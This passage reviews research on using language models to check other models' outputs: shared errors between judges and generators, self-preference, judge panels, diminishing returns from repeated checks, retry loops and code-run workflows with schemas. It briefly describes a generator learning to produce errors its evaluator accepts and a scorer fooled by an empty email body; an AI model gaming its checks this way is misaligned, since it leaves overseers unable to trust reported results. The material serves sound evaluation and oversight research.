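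The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it graded averaged 0.84. Much of that is legitimate, because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve high marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

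Leaderboards often leave the judge model out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but this doesn't remove the judge's bias towards models that resemble it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family.

### Errors that get harder to catch

Newer models have replaced all those that Kim's and Goel's groups tested. Both groups found that better models made more similar mistakes, so progress alone might make checking harder. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

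The stronger the generator, the less often evaluators caught its errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the evaluators showed the same trend, though the two Qwen models may also share errors because they come from one company. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, which makes it less likely that harder problems explain the trend.

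Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models more often miss a case early and then reason correctly from there, so the solution is coherent but wrong. When the researchers used another model to look for surface errors, it found them less often in solutions from stronger generators.

Using a stronger evaluator has limited benefit when the problems are hard or the generator is strong. Evaluators often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, and they judged poorly when they couldn't solve it. On hard mathematics problems, their balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable they were. When the generator was strong, filtering its answers with GPT-4o improved results little more than filtering them with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

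Checking helped generators of medium ability most, whose errors the checker could still detect. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found something similar with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult open-ended mathematics. All three most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. GPT-5 was worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own, so an outside model isn't always better at catching errors than the model that made them.

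A false-accept rate depends on both the generator and the evaluator, so a team that measures it once can't assume that it still holds after upgrading the generator. The upgraded generator's remaining errors are ones that the same evaluator is less likely to notice.

### Newer judges and mixed families

A judge of a different design might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested decision models, which choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing any reasoning. It compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

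They then compared 84 wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that verdict to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated the errors nearly as often.

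A verdict counts as "wrong" here if it differs from that of the human raters, who did not always agree. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Some of the shared errors may therefore have occurred because the judges interpreted a vague criterion the same way. But the judges also shared errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

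The overlap limits what the two kinds of judge can achieve together. Having a decision model handle the easy items and pass uncertain ones to a language model saves a lot of money. But when the second stage was one of the three cheaper language models, no such combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen on the test data.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why pairing models from different families gains so little. They call it a false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the two false-accept rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

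FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Halving each model's false-accept rate to 10% helps much more in this example, reducing it to 4.2% even with the correlation still at 0.36.

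Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations in that example in 15 open models from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families.

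Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair on the task at hand is far more informative than knowing which companies made the models. The models judged fixed claims with their reasoning turned off, so the figures might differ for reasoning models reading each other's drafts.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked at the models' own yes-or-no answers, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On a set of simple factual statements, the share was less than 3%.

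Without any labels, a developer can still find some shared errors by asking both models about a statement and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error, whichever statement is true. On the same three datasets, this test proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The test can't find errors that both models make consistently, which are probably the kind a good model makes most often.

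### When a second reviewer helps

A second model can still be useful even when models share errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Reviewers then looked for the errors, and a program matched their findings to the planted ones.

Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference was statistically significant, and mixed pairs generally did better across repeated runs. However, GPT-5.4 was the strongest reviewer in the experiment. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The mixed pair may therefore have outperformed the two Claude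 reviews because it combined different models, or just because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer.

The choice of outside reviewer mattered. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of the review's findings that match a planted error. GPT-5.4 scored about 32, and Claude scored 28.6 in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored 24.0 when it also saw the original request and 27.0 when it did not. It had no advantage over Claude despite coming from another company.

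Reviewing in a new session instead of the original conversation raised Claude's score by only 1.5 points, which was not significant. On average, 60% of the errors found by either of Claude's reviews were found by both, compared with 46% for reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4.

Even so, the two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they found 56.7%, but they would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent. Both missed 65 of the errors.

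The best reviewer also depended on the material. Claude did best on code, with an F1 of 40.7, but every outside reviewer outperformed it on tutorials. Outside reviewers also raised their own false alarms. In at least 136 cases, they appear to have flagged a real feature or tool as non-existent, perhaps because their training data didn't include it.

The experiment may have undercounted the errors Claude found, because the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English. A more important limitation is that the errors were planted. A model reviewing its own work usually has to find errors it generated itself, and Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. An outside reviewer might therefore be more useful for catching those errors than it was in Song's test.

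### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can be more informative than approval. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure the probability a second model assigns to each piece of the first model's answer, instead of asking the second model for a verdict. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error even though the first model was confident.

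On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap makes sense because a model's own uncertainty doesn't flag wrong answers that the model is confident in.

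The results depended heavily on how the second model was used. For pairs that differed noticeably in accuracy, asking the second model whether the answer was correct scored 0.52 on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Measuring its surprise at the answer scored 0.75. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.76, and this method was by far the best on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, at 0.90. This method takes more compute because the second model has to write an answer. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at judging answers directly.

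A second model's surprise at an answer fails to flag an error when both models have the same gap in their knowledge. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's surprise at the answers of Mistral-7B, a model of nearly equal accuracy, scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. A more capable second model generally helped on trivia but made no clear difference on MMLU, where some pairs of similar size from different families did best.

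### Panels of judges

If one outside model catches some errors, several might catch most of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

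On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong together 51 times. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have done so less than once. By a standard statistical formula, the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

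*Replacing Judges with Juries* had promoted panels and reported better results for them. Kohli attributes the difference to the comparison used. A panel usually beats its average member because individual quirks cancel out, but it can do worse than its best member when the weaker judges outvote that member. A developer still needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best.

People disagree on many of the items, so some of the judges' "errors" are matters of opinion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gave about 5.8 independent votes for human annotators. The models also gave only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

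A panel of judges sometimes outperforms the best single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for products in online shops. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *SLMJury* (2026), however, the best of ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

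Having copies of one model vote together adds almost nothing to accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a single Qwen3-1.7B judge was right 46.3% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 48.2% for five copies voting together.

Even pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models in a large panel fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than their pairwise correlations predicted. The excess remained when the pool had only one model from each provider. Its exact size is uncertain because the count is small, but no method of voting or choosing among those 15 models could have answered the 16 questions correctly.

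Developers are most likely to skip further checks when a verdict is unanimous. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to identify factual claims on which a panel's agreement is too risky to accept, and to check those claims against outside sources.

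## Why adding more checks gives less and less

A panel can overrule a judge that objects. A stricter design runs the checks in a row and outputs a draft only if every check accepts it. If each check had an independent 70% chance of catching each error, five in a row would let through about 0.2% of errors. The actual share is higher because some errors are much harder to catch than others.

### What one approval is worth

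Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of an approval. It is simplest in odds, the number of correct drafts for every wrong one:

odds after an accept = odds before × (true-accept rate / false-accept rate)

The true-accept rate is the share of correct drafts that the evaluator accepts. If an evaluator accepts 90% of correct drafts and 50% of wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1.8, so its approval raises the odds that a draft is correct from 4:1 to 7.2:1.

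An evaluator's approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by the ratio of its acceptance rate for correct drafts to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. An evaluator that accepts 95% of both leaves the odds unchanged. When the medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested approved their own answers, the odds grew by a factor of only about 1.15.

The false-accept rate also caps the value of an approval, because the true-accept rate can't exceed 100%. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) expresses this cap in bits, where one bit doubles the odds that the draft is correct. If an evaluator accepts 99% of wrong drafts, its approval carries at most 0.014 bits.

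### Retrying until something passes

When a checking loop retries until a draft passes, the only errors left in that draft are ones the evaluator missed.

More attempts raise the chance that something passes, but not the chance that what passes is right. Say a generator gets a hard question right in 20 of 100 drafts, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the right drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 18 right drafts and 24 wrong ones would pass, so the output is right 43% of the time, whether the loop stops at the first draft or the fiftieth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of a correct output from N attempts as

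(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of drafts that the evaluator accepts and a is the share that are both right and accepted. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result levels off at a/s, which is 0.18/0.42 in this example.

Across many questions, allowing more attempts makes the accepted answers less reliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval. They kept the first program that passed the benchmark's limited tests, then ran much more thorough tests on it. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Programs for easy tasks pass within the first few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more often wrong. When they treated a wrong program as four times as harmful as a correct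 one was beneficial, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

A draft that passes only after many others have been rejected is suspicious. Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct draft and 10% of wrong ones. On a question where half the drafts pass, 11% of the passing drafts are wrong. On a question where only one in eight passes, 78% of the passing drafts are wrong, because the evaluator would pass one in ten even if every draft were wrong.

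In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models given the same task marked only 24.4% and 12.6% of the last group wrong. A loop should therefore record how many attempts each output took, and stop after a few.

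### If the checks were independent

If several checks err independently, each approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by that check's ratio, which is the share of correct drafts it accepts divided by the share of wrong drafts it accepts. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an example in which the generator is right 55% of the time and each check accepts 80% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.

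| Checks passed | Share of drafts that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% |
| 1 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 98.7% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 99.92% |

Each check cuts the number of wrong drafts per right one to a quarter, so the failure rate falls exponentially as checks are added. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among drafts from the same generator would need about 1,400 drafts to be right 99.9% of the time.

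The calculation assumes that a wrong draft that passes one check is no more likely than other wrong drafts to pass the next. Aksu also proves that checks all using the same evidence can't beat the best single decision based on that evidence, but leaves open the theory of partly correlated checks.

### Why the surviving errors are the hard ones

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) addresses that problem by letting the false-accept rate vary from error to error. For example, 10,000 wrong drafts might include 7,500 with obvious errors and 2,500 with subtle ones. If the evaluator accepts obvious errors 10% of the time and subtle ones 90% of the time, it accepts 30% of the wrong drafts overall.

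| | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | All errors left | If every error had a 30% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After one check | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| After two checks | 75 | 2,025 | 2,100 | 900 |
| After three checks | 8 | 1,822 | 1,830 | 270 |

The first check works as well as expected, but it removes most of the obvious errors and few of the subtle ones. Three quarters of the errors that reach the second check are therefore subtle. The evaluator is no worse than before, but it tends to accept subtle errors, so the second check accepts 70% of all the errors it receives.

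In Han's basic model, the evaluator accepts every correct draft. An error with false-accept rate α passes k checks with probability α^k. The average of α^k over all the generator's errors is m_k, known as the k-th moment of the rate. If p₀ is the share of drafts that are right before checking, then the share that are right among those that pass all k checks is

r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) m_k)

If every error had the same rate, m_k would be that rate to the power k, and the result would match the Odds Law. When the rates differ, m_k is larger for any k above one, and more errors get through.

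In Han's main example, half the drafts are right, the average false-accept rate is 30%, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong draft is 0.3. The correlation would be 0 if every error had the same false-accept rate, and 1 if the evaluator always accepted some errors and never accepted the others. For two checks, m₂ is 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.153, so the share of passing drafts that are right is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.153), or 86.7%. Calculating the share for more than two checks requires an assumption about how false-accept rates vary across errors. Han uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

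| Checks | Right, if checks were independent | Right, with correlation 0.3 | Share of remaining errors that the latest check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

For five checks, the independent calculation predicts 99.8%, but the actual figure is 95.3%, so about 20 times as many of the approved drafts are wrong as predicted. With ten checks, about 3,000 times as many are wrong. Each added check still reduces failures, but by a smaller proportion than the one before. In this example, doubling the number of checks eventually cuts failures to about a third, whereas if the checks were independent, adding just one would cut them by more.

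### The blind-spot ceiling

If an evaluator never catches some errors, repeating its check won't remove them. When these make up 10% of all errors, m_k, the share of errors that pass all k checks, can't fall below 0.1. If half the drafts are right to begin with, reliability can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.909. If 80% are right, the limit is 0.976. In both cases, the checks multiply the odds that an accepted draft is right by at most ten, which is one divided by the share of errors the evaluator never catches. Raising the limit requires a check that can catch some of those errors, such as running the code.

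Brilliant reaches a related result through information theory. A hidden variable Z stands for the kinds of problem on which the generator and the evaluator both tend to fail. Suppose that, once the draft and Z are fixed, the verdicts carry no further information about whether the draft is right. Then

I(T; A₁, …, A_k | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where G is the draft, T is whether it is right, the A's are the k verdicts, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The right-hand side doesn't depend on k. Anyone who counts repeated approvals as independent evidence will grow more and more confident, while the limit on what the approvals can reveal stays the same.

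That limit isn't necessarily low, as Brilliant acknowledges. Nobody observes Z directly, and if Z fully determines whether a draft is correct, the inequality rules nothing out. In Han's model, Z can be a draft's own chance of acceptance, which is 1 for every correct draft. If it is below 1 for every error, Z separates right from wrong perfectly, and enough checks would eventually do the same. If it is also 1 for a tenth of the errors, no number of verdicts can distinguish those errors from correct drafts. Han's version is more useful in practice because a team can measure acceptance rates.

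### When another check does harm

Real evaluators also reject some correct drafts, and may repeatedly reject a correct answer in an unusual form. In another of Han's examples, the errors are the same as before, but the evaluator accepts correct drafts only 67% of the time on average, and accepts some more readily than others. Among drafts that pass every check, the share that are right rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. The calculation that assumes the checks are independent predicts almost 100% after twenty.

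Whether another check helps depends on which drafts are left. By Han's formulas, the fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct drafts and 74.2% of the remaining errors, so it helps very slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the remaining correct drafts and 77.7% of the remaining errors, so it does harm. The evaluator's average ratio of 2.2 implies only that the first check helps. By the fifth check, the system has also rejected 82% of the correct drafts.

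False rejects seem to reduce accuracy even if a loop replaces rejected drafts with new ones. Han suggests that they only slow the loop down, but in Iyengar's formula, rejecting more of the correct drafts lowers a by a larger proportion than s, so a/s falls and wrong drafts make up more of what passes.

False rejects do even more harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's proposed fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, along with a model's estimate of the chance that each fix was correct. Submitting one fix per issue solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the estimate was at least 50% solved 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct fixes and nothing replaced them. This measure doesn't count the benefit of holding back a wrong fix, which may matter more in practice.

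### Measuring the correlation

The correlation is fairly easy to estimate. A team collects the generator's own wrong answers on tasks with known solutions and asks the evaluator for two separate verdicts on each. Suppose the evaluator accepts 30% of the time overall and accepts both times on 15.3% of the answers. Independent verdicts would both be accepts only 9% of the time, and

correlation = (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

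Han stresses that the errors must be the generator's own, because an evaluator can catch other errors well and still miss these. The verdicts also need some randomness, because if an evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same draft, the correlation is 1 and repeating the check adds nothing.

The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one evaluator that always accepts a tenth of the errors and another that accepts that tenth 97% of the time. Their ceilings are 0.91 and 1, but their data look almost the same with five verdicts per error, and the difference becomes clear only with 50. The difference hardly matters to a team that runs a few checks, since an error with a 97% acceptance rate has an even chance of passing 23 checks in a row.

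All of Han's tests used synthetic data generated from the model. They show that the method recovers the right numbers if the model is true, but they don't show that real evaluators behave this way. The model also simplifies reality by giving each error a single acceptance rate for every check. This suits repeated calls to one evaluator better than a series of different evaluators.

### Repeated checks on real models

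Iyengar's data are closer to a real test, although Iyengar combined verdicts by majority vote instead of requiring every verdict to be an accept. Eight language-model judges assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B to 500 mathematics problems. Iyengar compared the verdict of one judge picked at random with the majority of nine such verdicts. The majority accepted more of the right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%). An accept from one judge therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.84, and an accept from the majority of nine multiplied them by about 1.79.

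Adding more checks helps less and less because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and voting only makes those answers more certain to be accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut false accepts by a quarter. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of GPQA questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points when the system had four candidate answers to choose from, and by 4.8 points when it had 64.

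A better check can achieve more than repeating a weak one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers, another model checks the answer, and an expensive model takes over if the check fails. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a small Qwen2.5 model, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 also rejected more right answers, about one in seven, but its approval still multiplied the odds that an answer was right by roughly 17, compared with at most 2.4 for GPT-4o mini. These figures are rough because there were only about 78 wrong answers.

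Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong check cancels the savings from the cheap model, because when GPT-4.1 did the checking, it sent 46% of the questions on to the expensive model. But 39% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect check would have sent on nearly as many.

A better generator makes the check less effective. When GPT-4o mini checked school mathematics, its false-accept rate rose from 12% for answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for answers from one with 14 billion, consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found.

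### When approved answers become training data

Developers often train models on outputs that have passed a check, so the models also learn to imitate wrong outputs that the check accepted. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of solutions, one accepted and one rejected, to favour the accepted one. Before this training, the model averaged 17.9 on five mathematics benchmarks. Training on 5,246 pairs, from two attempts per problem, raised the average to 21.7. Sixteen attempts per problem gave about three times as many pairs, 16,241, but raised the average only to 20.7.

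The extra pairs may include more false accepts, which could explain this. Rao and colleagues also argue that a solution found only after many attempts is unusual for the model, so learning from it requires a larger and less stable change to the model. The scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Rajput and colleagues compared two ways of training in a simulation that used simple classifiers instead of language models. Eight rounds of training on corrected versions of the rejected answers reduced the system's error rate from 33% to 25%. When the training data also included the accepted answers, the error rate fell only to 30%, because the model was learning from its own uncaught errors. With a perfect evaluator, the error rate was zero. Training on accepted answers therefore reduced the improvement but didn't eliminate it.

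With real language models, even training on corrections failed. Rajput and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a stronger model's answers to the questions it had failed, and the model got worse. The share of wrong answers that reached users ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the evaluator's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, so the exact figures might not repeat. The gap between the actual share and the estimate is more likely to recur, because the estimate leaves out the errors the evaluator accepts. To measure those errors, a team needs to check a sample of outputs some other way.

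A generator rewarded during training for getting its answers accepted may learn to produce errors that the evaluator accepts as readily as correct answers. Aksu points out that the ratio then falls to 1, however high it was before training, and an approval gives no evidence that an answer is correct.

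## How code runs the workflow and calls the model for single steps

Checks only catch errors a model has already made, but a code-run workflow gives the model fewer chances to make them because a program chooses the steps. The program for the report on eight web pages is short enough to write out.

### The eight-source report as a program

The program below is in pseudocode, a simplified programming notation. The text after each # is a comment.

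```
notes = {}            # findings, stored under each page's address
off_topic = []
for_a_person = []

for address in eight_addresses:
    page = fetch(address)
    summary = nothing

    for attempt in 1 to 3:
        reply = ask_model(INSTRUCTIONS, page)    # the leaf call
        save_to_log(address, attempt, reply)
        if has_required_form(reply):
            summary = reply
            leave this inner loop

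    if summary is nothing or summary.status == "unclear":
        add address to for_a_person
    else if summary.status == "off topic":
        add address to off_topic
    else:
        notes[address] = summary.findings

print_report(notes, off_topic, for_a_person)
```

Each reply from the model must have a status ("relevant", "off topic" or "unclear") and a list of findings. The outer loop takes the eight addresses in order and ends after the last one. For each page, the program requests a summary up to three times, until a reply has the required form. The last line prints each finding next to its address and lists the pages it left out.

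A model-run version also has a loop, but the model's replies determine what the loop does. *Building an internal agent* describes a version in which the harness sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model requests, and returns the result. This repeats until the model requests no more tools or the harness reaches a limit on tool use. If the model requests the first page twice, the harness fetches it twice. If the model requests only seven pages and then writes a report that supposedly covers eight, the job still ends.

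The program rules out these process errors. It can't cite page five without opening it, because an address enters the notes only after the program has fetched the page. It also can't attribute a finding from page six to page two, because the program, not the model, attaches the address. But the summary of page three may still contain a figure that isn't on the page, and the summary of page seven may accurately repeat a false statement. Having the program control the order of steps doesn't affect either error.

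The output is a list of findings. If the user wants prose, a ninth model call has to write it, and that call could again attach the wrong address to a finding.

### Inputs, state, retries and logs

Each call that summarizes a page receives only the instructions and that page, so a figure from page six can't end up in the summary of page three by mistake. But the model also can't detect contradictions between the two pages, so the developer has to anticipate them and add a step that compares the findings.

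The program keeps its state in variables such as `notes`, whereas a model running the job has to work out from the conversation which pages it has finished. The travel planner in *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses variables to track the current city, the remaining budget and the restaurants already in the plan. Before planning each meal, the program removes those restaurants from the options, so the model can't pick one twice.

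The retry limit caps the job at 24 model calls. The program retries only when a reply has the wrong form. If it retried until another model approved the summary, it would be a checking loop, and the summaries that passed would include the errors the evaluator tends to miss.

Retries are safe here because summarising a page twice does no harm, unlike sending a payment twice. LangChain's LangGraph framework can save a run's progress between steps. After an interruption, it restarts the unfinished step from the beginning and repeats any action the step had already taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents restored from a saved point can repeat payments for this reason. A step that affects the outside world should therefore first check a record of what it has already done.

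Logs let someone find out why page four went to a person. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes recording the starting state, the steps taken, the results of the checks and the accepted output, along with the prompt and model version. A step's output may differ between runs, as long as the rule for accepting it was fixed beforehand and the model can't change that rule. In the paper's example, two runs of a coding agent write different code to validate bank account numbers, and both pass. A third run fails because it uses an unapproved software library. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't test whether this improves results.

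### Context that grows with depth

Suppose each of the eight pages has 5,000 words. If the model runs the workflow, its prompt for the last page may contain all eight pages, or 40,000 words. If it rereads everything so far for each page, it reads 180,000 words in total. If code runs the workflow, each prompt contains 5,000 words of source text, and the total is 40,000. A model-run harness can shorten the conversation by summarising or dropping older parts, but Qi and colleagues point out that this may remove something the model needs later. They also note that models reason less well over long prompts, even when the text fits in the context window.

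LLM-as-Code, Qi and colleagues' design, handles context much as programming languages handle function calls. A running call gets the full context of the calls above it, but only a short summary of each finished call. Suppose function A calls function B, which calls the model for task C and then for task D. The prompt for D contains the context of A and B, plus one line about C. Prompt length therefore depends on how deeply the calls are nested, O(depth), rather than on how many steps have run, O(steps).

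That claim needs a qualification, because the summaries of finished calls accumulate. Under this rule, if a loop covers 500 pages, the prompt for the last page contains 499 summaries. The summaries are much shorter than the pages, but their total length still grows with the number of steps. The eight-source program avoids this by giving each leaf call only its own page.

### Why a valid form can hold false content

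A schema specifies the fields a reply must have, the type of value each field takes and sometimes the permitted values. Many model providers can enforce a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the schema as the model writes. This guarantees the form of the reply, but a summary with a wrong date can still fit the schema.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of replies fitted the schema, depending on the model, and with constraints all of them did. Some content also improved, because the schema forced models to write prices as plain numbers, and the numbers were right. But one task required a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search. Its reply still fitted the schema, which required only one action.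 Another model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This reply received full marks because the scoring only checked that the email had a body.

Larger models fill in wrong values too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score and followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the answer key, and fewer than half of its replies were right in every field. In one example of such an error, a reply describes someone as an "American country music artist" when the source doesn't give a nationality. Exact matching is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the key has "American". With partial credit for near matches, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The models ran with little or no reasoning.

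Enforcing a schema helps most when a model would otherwise get the format wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on a test of whether models call the right function with the right inputs, a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid replies by 15.5 percentage points and its share of correct replies by 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already produced valid replies, and the schema didn't make them more accurate.

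A schema can even encourage hallucination. If it requires a publication date and the page has none, the model has to write one anyway. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy can fall when providers enforce a complex schema, and suggests that this is partly because the model can no longer skip a field or leave it empty. A field should therefore allow an answer such as "not stated". The "unclear" status in the eight-source program has the same purpose for whole pages.

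### Letting the model choose a branch

The status field also lets the model influence the path. Deciding whether a page is off topic takes judgment, so the model does it, but the program has only three branches. A reply such as "probably relevant" doesn't fit the schema, so the program asks again. After three such replies, it sends the page to a person. The model can't add a fourth branch or skip to the end of the job, though it can still choose the wrong branch and drop a useful page.

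Qi and colleagues use the same method for larger decisions. A function can call the model to choose the next stage and then branch on the answer. For an open-ended task, such as looking for security problems in code, the model chooses each step inside a loop, while the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping conditions.

Code can choose the branch without a model when a measurement can settle the question. In Qiu and colleagues' workflow for diagnosing memory failures, the program compares memory use with a threshold of 90%. A model reading the same figures might use a different threshold each time.

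*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose between larger branches. Each of three models read a task and picked one of four ways of working, such as following a fixed plan or trying several plans and keeping the best result. A program then ran the matching procedure every time, but the models chose poorly. For every model and benchmark, always using the best single procedure would have solved more tasks than letting the model choose. A developer who can test the branches in advance may get better results by always running the best one.

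### How much scripting the path can help

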